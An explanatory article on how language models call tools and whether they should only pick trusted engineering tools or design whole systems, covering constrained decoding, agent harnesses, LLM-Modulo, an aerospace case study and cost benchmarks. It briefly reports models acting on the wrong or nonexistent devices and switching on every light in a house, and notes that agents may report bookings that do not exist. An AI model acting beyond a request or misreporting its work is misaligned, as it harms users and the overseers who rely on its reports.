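# Language models for choosing tools and for designing whole systems: how reliable each is

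## How a language model calls a tool, and how that differs from designing something

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers use these models in two ways. A model can choose an existing piece of software, such as a stress solver or a drawing command, and fill in its inputs, or it can produce the design itself, such as a program, a circuit board or a machine part. Many engineers trust models to choose tools but not to produce designs. Others think the best models can now handle a whole project, and a third group thinks the outcome depends more on the surrounding software and automatic checks than on how much freedom the model has.

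The same mechanism, the tool call, sits underneath both jobs.

### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call (or function call) is a structured message in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments. Other software, not the model, runs the function and puts the result back into the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available functions. The model replies with a call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the output in a second request. The model then writes its answer or makes another call.

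The model receives a schema for each function, a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose, arguments and argument types. OpenAI inserts these schemas into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax it trained the model on. The schemas take up space in the system message, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than about 20 functions at the start of a turn.

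Suppose someone has modelled a steel plate, 100 mm by 60 mm and 5 mm thick, in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which is software for building exact geometric models of parts. They type "put a 6 mm hole in the middle". The function below is invented, but its layout follows Anthropic's documentation.

```json
{
  "name": "add_hole",
  "description": "Cut a round hole straight through a part. Measures x and y from the lower-left corner of the chosen face.",
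  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "part_id": {"type": "string"},
      "face": {"type": "string", "enum": ["top", "bottom"]},
      "x_mm": {"type": "number"},
      "y_mm": {"type": "number"},
      "diameter_mm": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["part_id", "face", "x_mm", "y_mm", "diameter_mm"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
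```

With this schema, the request and the plate's dimensions in its context, the model writes:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_017",
  "name": "add_hole",
  "input": {"part_id": "plate_01", "face": "top", "x_mm": 50, "y_mm": 30, "diameter_mm": 6}
}
```

The application reads the message, passes the five values to its own hole-cutting routine, and returns the outcome under the same identifier:

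```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_017",
  "content": "Hole cut in plate_01. Nearest edge: 27 mm."
}
```

If the routine fails, for example because no part has that name, the application returns the error text with an `is_error` flag, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. The model can then retry with a corrected call.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write the same process as mathematics. A tool $t_i$ has a name $n_i$, documentation $d_i$, parameters $p_i$ and executable code $e_i$. Given a user's query $q$, the model $M$ produces a sequence of text

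$$s \sim P_M(s \mid q, (n_1,d_1,p_1), \dots, (n_n,d_n,p_n)).$$

If $s$ contains a call $c$, the system computes the result $r_i = e_i(\text{args}_i)$, and the model continues from a context that now includes $c$ and $r_i$. The code $e_i$ does not appear in the first expression, so the model relies only on the description. If the description puts the origin at the plate's corner but the code measures from its centre, a sensible choice of (50, 30) sends the drill to the corner opposite the described origin.

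Calling a tool is harder for a language model when the software was built for people. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, point out that much of what a program will do depends on the state of its screen. A draughtsman clicks a face and then presses "hole", but a function that a model calls has to take the face as an explicit argument.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

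At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. Nothing in that procedure rules out a missing brace, or the text "6 mm" where the function expects a number. Constrained decoding does. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the general algorithm. Before each draw, a separate program tests whether each candidate token $t_j$, added to the text so far, would satisfy the constraints. It returns a mask, with $m_j = 1$ for tokens that pass and $m_j = 0$ for the rest, and the sampler draws from what remains:

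$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}$$

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a commercial version, which converts the schema into a grammar and recomputes the permitted tokens after each token. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the August 2024 model gpt-4o matched the schema 93% of the time from training alone and 100% of the time with the constraint. A refusal, or a reply that hits its length limit, can still leave the message incomplete. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* similarly promises that the function's name will come from the list provided and that the inputs will follow the schema. For example, a booking function that expects a whole number of passengers will receive 2, not "two".

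Neither promise means the call is right. Suppose the user wants a hole for an M6 bolt. The bolt is 6 mm across and needs a hole of about 6.6 mm to pass freely, so a call with a diameter of 6 satisfies the schema but makes the hole too small. A call that swaps x and y also satisfies the schema, but it puts the hole in the wrong place on the plate, at (30, 50). A tighter schema that allowed only standard drill sizes would help a little. It would exclude 600, but it would have to include 6, which is a standard size.

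The mask can even turn a nearly correct answer into a wrong one. For example, when filling in `face`, the model might give 60% probability to "upper", 30% to "bottom" and 10% to "top". If the schema forbids "upper", masking raises "bottom" to 75%, even though most of the original probability was on "upper", which means the same as "top".

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested small open models on a public set of function-calling problems, measuring separately whether their calls were well-formed and whether they were correct. A program checked correctness by comparing each call with the expected one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote well-formed calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52% to 57.5%.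 Verma thinks the small gain in correct calls probably came from calls that were right in substance but badly formed.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted tool names can also affect whether it calls a tool at all. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters requests with ten candidate tools each; for half the requests, no listed tool was suitable. The constrained decoder could still output "None". For the smallest model, tested in English and already limited to a one-line answer, the constraint raised correct picks from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. At 4 billion parameters, correct refusals fell less, from 57.0% to 48.2%, and in Korean they did not fall at either size. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the results probably don't generalize well to the largest systems. Testing refusals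 separately is still useful at any size, because permitting "None" doesn't make the model more likely to choose it when no tool is suitable.

### Router, workflow and agent

Most jobs take more than one call, and systems differ in what selects the next step. A router is a model that only chooses which existing tool should handle a request and with what arguments. Given "put a 6 mm hole in the middle", it outputs the `add_hole` call. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of model and tool steps in advance, such as cutting the hole, recomputing the weight and updating the drawing. An agent chooses each step in a loop, using the results of earlier ones. It might measure the plate, cut the hole, and then move the hole if the result shows that it is too close to the edge.

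Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes its main distinction between workflows and agents, and counts routing as one kind of workflow because predefined code follows each choice. In an agent, the application runs each tool call the model makes and sends back the result, repeating until the model replies without a call. Programmers usually also limit the number of rounds.

The software that runs this loop is the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and feedback, and it applies the stopping rule. Usage of the term has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that executes, but notes that for products such as Claude Code, a programming agent, "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for reading test results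 because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent's score always belongs to the model and harness together.

A score also depends on the checker, the program or procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated requirement. Examples include a software test suite, a simulator, and the design-rule check that compares a circuit layout with the manufacturer's limits. Anthropic calls a checker a "grader", and its guide compares three kinds. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A second language model handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary between runs and need calibrating against human judgments. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. All three work better when they examine the outcome rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent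 reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check that the reservation exists in the database. For the plate, a checker would open the CAD file and look for a 6 mm hole at (50, 30).

### History: from MRKL to MCP

The first approach used the language model as a router. In 2022 researchers at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, described MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language), in which the model sends parts of a question to specialist modules such as a calculator or a database. Later that year ReAct, from Princeton and Google, added a loop in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions and takes in each result before the next action. Its best-known tools were only three Wikipedia functions, according to Winston and Just in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*. ReAct relied on examples in the prompt, while Toolformer, which Meta published in February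 2023, trained the model to call tools. Wang and colleagues credit Toolformer with showing that a model can learn when to call a tool, which one to call, and what arguments to give it.

OpenAI added function calling to its commercial service in June 2023, according to the course page *Function Calling Mechanism Explained*. Early formats required extra work from programmers. For example, Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* tells them to set the closing marker of a call as a stop signal, so that the model stops writing there. Developers had to connect each application to each tool separately until late 2024, when Anthropic released MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard by which software offers its functions to models. The maker of a CAD program can now write one MCP connection that works with any harness that supports the standard.

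### Four levels of freedom

Tasks that rely on tool calls can differ greatly in how much they leave the model to decide. Suppose an L-shaped steel bracket is bolted to a wall with two M8 bolts and carries a 400 N load, roughly the weight of 40 kg, 120 mm from the wall.

At the first level, the model calls one function. For example, a user might ask for a third bolt hole, 9 mm across, at a stated position. The model must choose the right function and copy those values into it. Only one call, or very few, would be correct, so a program can check the model's output against a list of correct answers.

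The second level is a fixed analysis process. A programmer has set the order of the steps: load the geometry, assign the material, hold the bolt holes still, apply the force, divide the part into small elements, solve for stress, and report the peak. The model supplies the values, including the material, the size and direction of the force, and the element size. It cannot skip a step, but it can enter 40 N instead of 400 N, and the process will still produce a normal-looking report, with stresses at a tenth of their correct values.

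Altering an existing bracket is the third level. If the request is "Take 20% off the weight and keep the peak stress under 120 MPa", the model has to choose between slots, a taper and a thinner leg. Someone else has still made most of the design decisions, since the old part already has a material, a manufacturing method and a shape that fits its surroundings. The checker can also compare the new part with the old one. The danger is that the model may change a feature whose purpose isn't recorded in the file, such as a notch that leaves room for a cable.

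At the fourth level the model designs the bracket from a brief, a statement of what is wanted, that gives only the load and the mounting points. This is end-to-end design: a complete artefact, including every decision that the brief leaves open. For this bracket those are at least:

- the general form: bent sheet, welded plates, a machined block, a casting or a 3D print;
- the material, and any coating against corrosion;
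- thicknesses, bend radii, and whether to add a rib in the corner;
- hole sizes, distances from hole to edge, and room for a spanner;
- whether the load is steady, sudden or repeated, and whether it ever acts sideways;
- the safety factor, and how far the bracket may sag;
- the temperature and weather it must survive;
- what else occupies the space around it;
- tolerances, quantity and cost;
- which tests count as proof that it works.

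A short calculation shows how much the design depends on these. If the horizontal leg is a flat strip of width $b$ and thickness $t$, the bending stress where it meets the wall leg is $\sigma = 6M/(bt^2)$, with $M = 400 \times 120 = 48{,}000$ N·mm. A strip 50 mm wide and 5 mm thick reaches about 230 MPa, just under the 235 MPa at which ordinary structural steel begins to yield. At 8 mm thick, the stress drops to 90 MPa. Both brackets pass this stress check, as would a solid block of steel. Choosing between the brackets requires a safety factor and some knowledge of how the load behaves, and the brief contains neither.

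The messages look the same at this level. The model may build the bracket from hundreds of calls like `add_hole`, or write a program that builds it. The levels differ in how many decisions people have already built into the tools. Whoever wrote `add_hole` decided that holes are round and go straight through. An engineering firm could offer a function called `generate_bracket`, which takes a load and a set of mounting points and returns a finished part designed by the firm's own rules. A model that calls it is working at the first level, even though the user typed a fourth-level brief, because the engineers who wrote the function chose the form, the material and the safety factor.

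## The case for limiting the model to choosing trusted tools

A firm that puts its own rules into a function like `generate_bracket` keeps the design decisions with its engineers, and the model only has to work out what the user wants. Supporters think this arrangement should be the norm in engineering. Two supporters, García Alarcia and Golkar, build design assistants for spacecraft at the Technical University of Munich. In *A computation engine for numerical system requirements generation* (2024), they describe language models as "statistical engines" and consider them a poor fit for deterministic computation, which always gives the same output for the same input. Their assistant therefore hands calculations to a library of tested functions, such as one that works out a satellite's orbital period from its altitude.

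The blogger burhop, in *Who Will Control AI-Native Engineering?*, divides the work the same way for CAD. A model needs to understand enough to plan a sensible change, for example that a hole may belong to a repeated pattern, but it "should call deterministic tools for construction, regeneration, checking, simulation, and manufacturing". For chip design, *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) has the model coordinate the work while established tools "remain responsible for enforcing correctness".

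### What the argument assumes

The argument starts from the claim that engineering tools are validated and repeatable. That claim holds only if someone has tested the version in use on similar problems. A firm that has checked its stress solver against measurements on bent-sheet brackets has good reason to trust the solver for those brackets, but less reason to trust it for a 3D-printed lattice.

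Supporters also point out that a model's output is neither validated nor repeatable. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis program that sends a fixed temperature and random seed to the model's provider, and warns that identical output "is not guaranteed across vendors or routing".

This creates a difficulty for the view itself, because the choice of tool is also a model's output. Its supporters mostly answer that the system is auditable, meaning that someone can later reconstruct what it did. The hazard-analysis program logs every model call with a time and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A log is especially useful when the model only chooses tools, because an auditor can feed the recorded calls to the same versions of the tools and get the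 same numbers without running the model. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a system that also makes its handling of failures auditable. The system accepts only calls to listed tools with valid arguments. When a solver aborts, the system classifies the failure and replans by a deterministic procedure, so an outsider can reconstruct the decision without access to the model's internals.

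The argument also assumes that interpretation can be separated from computation and that the model is good at interpretation. Supporters disagree about how much counts as interpretation. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and error handling should all be ordinary code, because sampling cannot guarantee that a loop runs the right number of times. If a part has 40 load cases, for example, a program should loop through them. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) is more permissive. It lets the model's work vary inside a "Deterministic Envelope", where engineers fix the required properties of the result and the exit conditions in advance, and a change enters the official version of the software only after it passes the checks.

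### LLM-Modulo: the model suggests and checkers decide

The best-known academic version of this caution comes from research on planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 34% of problems when given one example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, GPT-4 solved 4%. Models were also bad at checking answers. On graph-colouring problems, GPT-4's results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it passed over correct colourings it had already found.

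The proposed system, LLM-Modulo, works in a loop. The model generates a complete candidate plan, and a set of outside critics checks it. "Hard" critics test correctness. For classical planning problems, one can be VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of the actions. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every hard critic.

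Any plan that comes out is therefore correct as far as the hard critics can test, however unreliable the model is. The loop cannot guarantee that a plan comes out at all, since that depends on the model eventually guessing a good one. With VAL as the critic, the success rate in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. If every guess had an independent one-in-three chance, 15 guesses would solve nearly everything:

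$$1 - (2/3)^{15} \approx 0.998.$$

So on some problems the model evidently kept missing. With disguised names, where it rarely produced plausible candidates, the loop reached only about 10%.

LLM-Modulo gives the model more freedom than a menu of tools does. Kambhampati and colleagues object to using models as "glorified translators" that restate a problem for a conventional solver. *SokoBench* (2026) tested that arrangement on box-pushing puzzles and found it considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the model to propose whole plans, partly because a solver can handle only problems that fit its formal language. They also warn that being able to call a tool doesn't mean that a series of calls will reach the goal. LLM-Modulo therefore supports putting outside software in charge of correctness, but gives much less support to restricting the model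 to a list of tools.

A later result also weakens the claim in their title. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks without tools and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. It still solved 231 when the names in the tasks were replaced by random strings. This weakens the case for keeping models away from planning more than the case for an outside checker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks and VAL identified which of its plans were valid. The conventional planners are also still more efficient. They ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while the models needed large clusters and orders of magnitude more energy.

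### DUCTILE: a jet engine part at GKN Aerospace

Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, tested the division of labour between model and tools on a realistic industrial job at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet engine components that employs the first author. They note that a conventional script written for one file format stops working when a supplier switches to another, and engineers lose hours repairing it. DUCTILE assigns "adaptive orchestration" to the model, which reads the company's written procedure, inspects the data and chooses the next step. Verified engineering tools then execute the steps deterministically. The model's variability is useful for orchestration because the inputs keep changing.

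The part was a turbine rear structure. A neighbouring component had changed, so the engine's manufacturer sent new loads, while the shape, the finite element mesh and the analysis method stayed the same. The new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

| Previous analysis | New analysis | Effect on a fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| JSON file | YAML file | Needs a new file reader |
| SI units | Imperial units | Wrong numbers, no warning |
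| Points named port and starboard | Points named left and right | A later step fails |
| No correction | Multiply forces in the x direction by 1.04 | Wrong numbers, no warning |

Changes are dangerous when they trigger no warning. A program that reads 1,000 pounds-force as 1,000 newtons understates the load by a factor of about 4.4, and the stress solver will still run without reporting an error.

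Two GKN engineers each did the load-processing step with an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. One asked the agent for a plan. It found all four differences while reading the files and proposed seven steps, which the engineer approved. The agent then wrote and ran a processing script, and the engineer inspected the script and the output files. The other engineer, who had never worked with agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both engineers ended up with the same load files.

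To test repeatability, the researchers used a different harness and a longer job in which the agent prepared the loads, then built and solved the finite element model, with a simulated connection to the company's computing cluster. The agent did this ten times on the same scenario, and a company expert judged all ten results correct. In their March 2026 preprint, which covered ten runs of the load-processing step alone, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues say they didn't change the prompt, tools or context between runs. The four differences between the inputs and the written procedure were also the same every time. The runs therefore show whether the agent can repeat a success, but not how it would handle a fifth kind of difference. In another version of the test, the instructions told the agent to stop if the inputs didn't match the procedure. In all ten runs, it listed all four differences and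 stopped before calling the loads tool.

Ten successes are weaker evidence than they sound. If an agent passes $k$ independent runs out of $k$, the lower limit on its true success rate, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

For $k = 10$ this gives 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that supporting a rate of 90% would take 29 straight passes, and supporting 99% would take 299. They recommend at least ten before deployment, and more for critical tasks.

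The perfect score also came after many fixes. During development, some tools had wrong descriptions, and two company documents specified different settings for the cluster. The written procedure left out steps that experienced engineers knew by heart, so the team had to add them. Smaller Claude models still made errors after these fixes, and the researchers moved from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, the largest of the three.

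Orchestration and execution were also less separate than the summary suggests. According to the preprint, the agent's own script handled the unit conversion and the 1.04 factor. Nobody had validated that script beforehand, so catching errors in it depended on an engineer reading it. The engineers also still had to approve the plan and judge whether the results made physical sense, apart from any formal sign-off. The researchers noticed their own attention slipping during this work, and they were more tempted to accept an output once a second agent had approved it. As one remedy, they suggest planting errors in the agent's responses, as airports insert fake weapons into baggage scans, but they have not tested this.

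### A physics assistant that never does the physics

A program for particle physicists limits the language model's role more strictly. Physicists often extend the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, by adding hypothetical fields. They then have to derive the Lagrangian, the expression that lists every interaction the theory allows, and it is easy to miss a term. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (Saad, 2026) presents bsm_agent, an assistant that takes a plain-language description of the new fields and returns the complete Lagrangian.

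The language model turns the description into a structured record of whether the field is a scalar or a fermion, how the known forces act on it, and, for a scalar, whether it is real or complex. If the user has left something out, the program proposes an interpretation and asks for confirmation. Symbolic algebra code then does all the derivations. For interactions among scalar fields, it tries every product of up to four fields and keeps those that the theory's symmetries permit. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field $H$ and its conjugate $H^\dagger$ give 14 such products, of which the symmetries permit only $HH^\dagger$ and $HHH^\dagger H^\dagger$. The code then expands the terms into components and derives the particles' mass matrices. The model "never generates the Lagrangian", in Saad's words, and text matching handles simple commands without it.

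This is close to the ideal case for the view, because the rules are exact, a complete answer exists, and a person would struggle to notice one missing term. One of the extensions that Saad timed has 101 terms, and the code constructed it in 1.5 seconds. But the timings measure only the algebra, not how often the language model interprets a request correctly. If the model records a fermion as a scalar, the code will derive a correct Lagrangian for the wrong theory, which is why there is a confirmation step.

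### Choosing can be cheap

If the model only has to choose tools, a small one may be enough. In 2024, García Alarcia and Golkar found that models with 2 to 7 billion parameters could not reliably call functions with the right names and arguments, and that reliable calls required about 70 billion. Saad's assistant now runs with a 20-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) measured the savings in a working home-automation system. Their software calls a language model at five points, and they tested nine models at each, using 280 cases from a house and an office. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best all-round local model and two commercial models.

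| What the model has to do | Gemma4 26B (local) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a request into one of four kinds | 91.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Classify a home-management request | 96.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Choose devices and commands | 94.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the automation's code | 80.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

The gap between the local model and the commercial ones was statistically significant only for writing code, and the check there was lenient, requiring only that the code compile and define the required functions. There may also be a smaller gap in choosing devices, since Sonnet 5 did better than Gemma4 26B in all five cases where their results differed.

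Choosing devices accounted for 81% of the cost when a commercial model handled every step. The prompt for this step lists every device in the building and averages about 28,000 tokens. Yet a local model with 12 billion parameters got 95.7% of these cases right. On the full test, using Sonnet 5 throughout cost $12.13 and scored 95.4%, while using it only for planning and code, with local models for the rest, cost $2.15 and scored 93.9%. In the live test, which a person judged, both arrangements succeeded in 39 of the 43 cases left after excluding three that ran into limits of the surrounding software. The mixed arrangement cost 28% as much as using Sonnet 5 throughout. An all-local system succeeded in 35 cases. These costs exclude the local computer, a high-end machine with 128 GB of memory, and its electricity.

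Size was a poor predictor of safety among the small models. When users asked for devices that the building didn't have, Gemma4 E2B operated something anyway 87% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, never did, but only because it returned an empty list for every request.

These savings apply to a model that makes one narrow choice at a time. GKN's agent had to read a long procedure, notice what had changed and plan several steps, and the smaller models weren't good enough for that. A firm that wants DUCTILE's flexibility will probably have to pay more than it would for a router.

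### Designs that the menu leaves out

A menu of tools contains only what its makers thought of. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues complain that older systems that encode engineers' rules cannot accommodate a design parameter their builders did not foresee. Saad's assistant has the same kind of limit. It handles new scalar and fermion fields, but a physicist cannot use it to add a new force.

The menu's limits matter little for the GKN job, where the shape was already settled, but they matter a great deal when a bracket brief leaves the form open. If `generate_bracket` makes only bent-sheet parts, the user will never see a casting, even where a casting would be lighter and cheaper. The firm can add functions for castings and welded plates, or offer general operations such as "draw a profile" and "extrude it". General operations allow almost any shape, but they leave the design decisions to the model,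 which the menu was meant to prevent.

LLM-Modulo is a better solution. Its checkers test a design against the requirement, so they don't have to be built with that design in mind. A stress solver, for example, can analyse a bracket with a shape that nobody at the firm has drawn before. Supporters who adopt this approach keep the trusted tools but no longer limit the model to choosing among them.

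### The wrong trusted tool

A validated tool correctly answers the question it receives, but the model chooses that question and can choose the wrong one. In the home-automation test, the models issued 70 commands in response to requests that the building could not fulfil, and 53 of those commands named a real but wrong device. This happened despite a warning in the prompt that "acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing". Constrained decoding would not have stopped these 53 commands, because each named a valid device. Large models make similar mistakes. When someone asked the live system to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened, the version that used Sonnet 5 throughout switched on every light in the house. The versions with local models replied that there was no door sensor.

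A wrong choice in engineering can be much harder to see. Take a steel rod 10 mm in diameter and 1 m long, pinned at both ends, with 2,000 N pressing along its length. A model that calls a static stress solver will get back about 25 MPa, roughly a tenth of the stress at which ordinary steel yields. That figure is correct, but the rod would buckle at about 1,000 N, and it takes a buckling analysis to find that out. The model may have had both analyses to choose from, both fully validated.

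Supporters can fairly reply that a choice is easier to review than a calculation. A tool's name and five arguments fit on one line, whereas an error in a model's own derivation could be anywhere. The GKN engineer had seven steps to check against a written procedure. For the rod, such a review works only if the procedure mentions buckling or the reviewer thinks of it.

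## The case for giving the model the whole project

A model given the whole project could run both the stress and the buckling analysis on the steel rod and find that the rod buckles. It could then thicken the rod from 10 to 15 mm, which raises the buckling load about fivefold, and run both analyses again. People who favour giving models whole projects think this cycle of building, testing and revising matters more than getting any single function call right. They think a short menu of functions mostly hinders this cycle.

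### Fifty holes, one call at a time or in a loop

Every tool call is a very short program. The line `add_hole("plate_01", "top", 50, 30, 6)` does the same thing as the JSON message that cut a hole in the steel plate, so a model that can write and run code can do anything a router can. It can also store a result, repeat a call, or make one call depend on the outcome of another.

Suppose the user wants to turn the 100 mm by 60 mm plate into a loudspeaker grille, with fifty 3 mm holes in the spiral pattern of sunflower seeds. Hole number $k$ lies at distance $r_k$ from the plate's centre, at angle $\theta_k$:

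$$r_k = 3.5\sqrt{k}\ \text{mm}, \qquad \theta_k = 137.5^\circ \times k.$$

With separate calls, the model has to calculate 100 coordinates itself, starting with (47.42, 32.36), and write each one into a message. The schema accepts any number, so an error in one cosine puts a hole in the wrong place without a warning. If the model waits for each result before making the next call, it also has to reread all its earlier calls and results each time. At 120 tokens per call and result, that adds up to about 147,000 tokens. Sending several calls at once reduces the rereading but not the arithmetic.

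With code, the model writes this once:

```python
from itertools import combinations
from math import cos, dist, radians, sin, sqrt

holes = []
for k in range(1, 51):
    r, angle = 3.5 * sqrt(k), radians(137.5 * k)
    holes.append((50 + r * cos(angle), 30 + r * sin(angle)))

thinnest = min(dist(a, b) for a, b in combinations(holes, 2)) - 3
if thinnest < 2:
    raise ValueError(f"Only {thinnest:.1f} mm of steel between two holes")

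for x, y in holes:
    add_hole("plate_01", "top", x, y, 3)
```

The computer now does the trigonometry. Before cutting, the program also measures the strip of steel between every pair of holes, 1,225 pairs in all, and stops if any strip is narrower than 2 mm. The narrowest here is 2.6 mm, so the cutting goes ahead. With 4 mm holes it would be 1.6 mm, and the program would stop and send the model an error message with an instruction to spread the pattern out.

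Code makes some mistakes worse, since one wrong constant in the loop moves all fifty holes. Constrained decoding also helps less with code, because a Python grammar guarantees only that the program is well-formed, whereas a schema can at least require a face called "top" or "bottom".

### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, measured how much code helps. In their method, CodeAct, the model writes a piece of Python at each turn, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the output or error message. They wrote 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which need several calls to several tools. They gave 17 models the same tools in Python, JSON and a fixed text format. Each model had ten turns per task to reach the exact answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of six models solved.

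| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2 | 26.8 | 20.7 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The best model also took fewer turns with Python, averaging 5.5 against 7.6 with JSON. The benefit came from combining calls. In a separate test that asked for one call at a time, the same version of GPT-4 was right 82.7% of the time with JSON and 76.7% with Python. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the commercial models had extra training in JSON.

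All these models are about three years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern still matters for the argument. The strongest models gained a lot from code, while several of the weakest solved almost nothing in any format.

### Calling MCP tools from code

By late 2025 developers were connecting agents to hundreds or thousands of tools through MCP, and the tool descriptions alone could fill much of a model's context. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* proposed presenting each tool as a code file in a folder. The model looks through the folder, opens the few files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools.

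Anthropic's example is an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce sales record. If the model calls each tool directly, the transcript passes through it twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may miscopy the text. If the model writes code instead, the text goes straight from one service to the other. Anthropic says total token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, a 98.7% reduction. But it attributes that reduction to loading only the tool descriptions the job needs, which a router with a good search function could also do.

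Side-by-side tests have found smaller savings. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes replacing a set of tool schemas with a single tool, `run_python`, which cut token overhead by 53% on identical tasks. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, compared the two approaches on web-browsing tools and found that code reduced total tokens by 77%, from 775,197 to 175,081. The model's own output more than doubled, from 4,345 tokens to 9,585, because it had to write programs. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost falls by about 73%.

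There is less evidence that the newer systems also get more answers right. GrowwStacks, an automation vendor, says Anthropic's version improves accuracy by 11%, uses 24% fewer input tokens, and became generally available in February 2026. This is a second-hand summary and much weaker evidence than the CodeAct experiment.

Some people who build agents have gone further than Anthropic suggested. The developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on the post under the same title, wrote that he doesn't use MCP "at all any more" with coding agents because he gets better results from command-line programs and code libraries. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Anthropic's Code Execution Article*, takes the post to mean that agents should use MCP to find out how a tool works and then write "actual code" to use it. Both recommend code as a way to use tools, but neither says that a model should design a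 whole product from a brief.

### Why better models might need fewer restrictions

A fixed sequence of steps reflects a guess about what the model would get wrong without it. Suppose the bracket analysis always runs in the order load, mesh, solve, report, and the workflow stops because meshing fails on a tiny rounded corner. An agent could read the error, remove the rounding, mesh again and mention the change in its report. A 2023 model with that freedom might have repeated the failing step or deleted the wrong feature, so stopping was sensible. As models get better at recovering from errors, the fixed order blocks more jobs that would have succeeded and prevents fewer bad results.

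Training can directly teach a model to recover from mistakes. The model attempts a task with many steps, a checker scores the outcome, and the training procedure reinforces the choices made in successful attempts. Some of those attempts include a mistake and its repair, so the model learns to repair as well as to plan. In an early version of this, Wang, Chen and colleagues collected 7,000 interactions, selecting for cases in which a model improved its plan along the way, and trained two small open models to imitate them.

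There is some evidence that the need for restrictions does shrink. At GKN Aerospace, the smaller Claude models made errors in a job that the largest one then completed ten times out of ten. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The human may have chosen worse than usual at these points, which would raise Claude's score in both months but wouldn't explain the increase. The measured length of the tasks that models can finish alone has also risen steeply.

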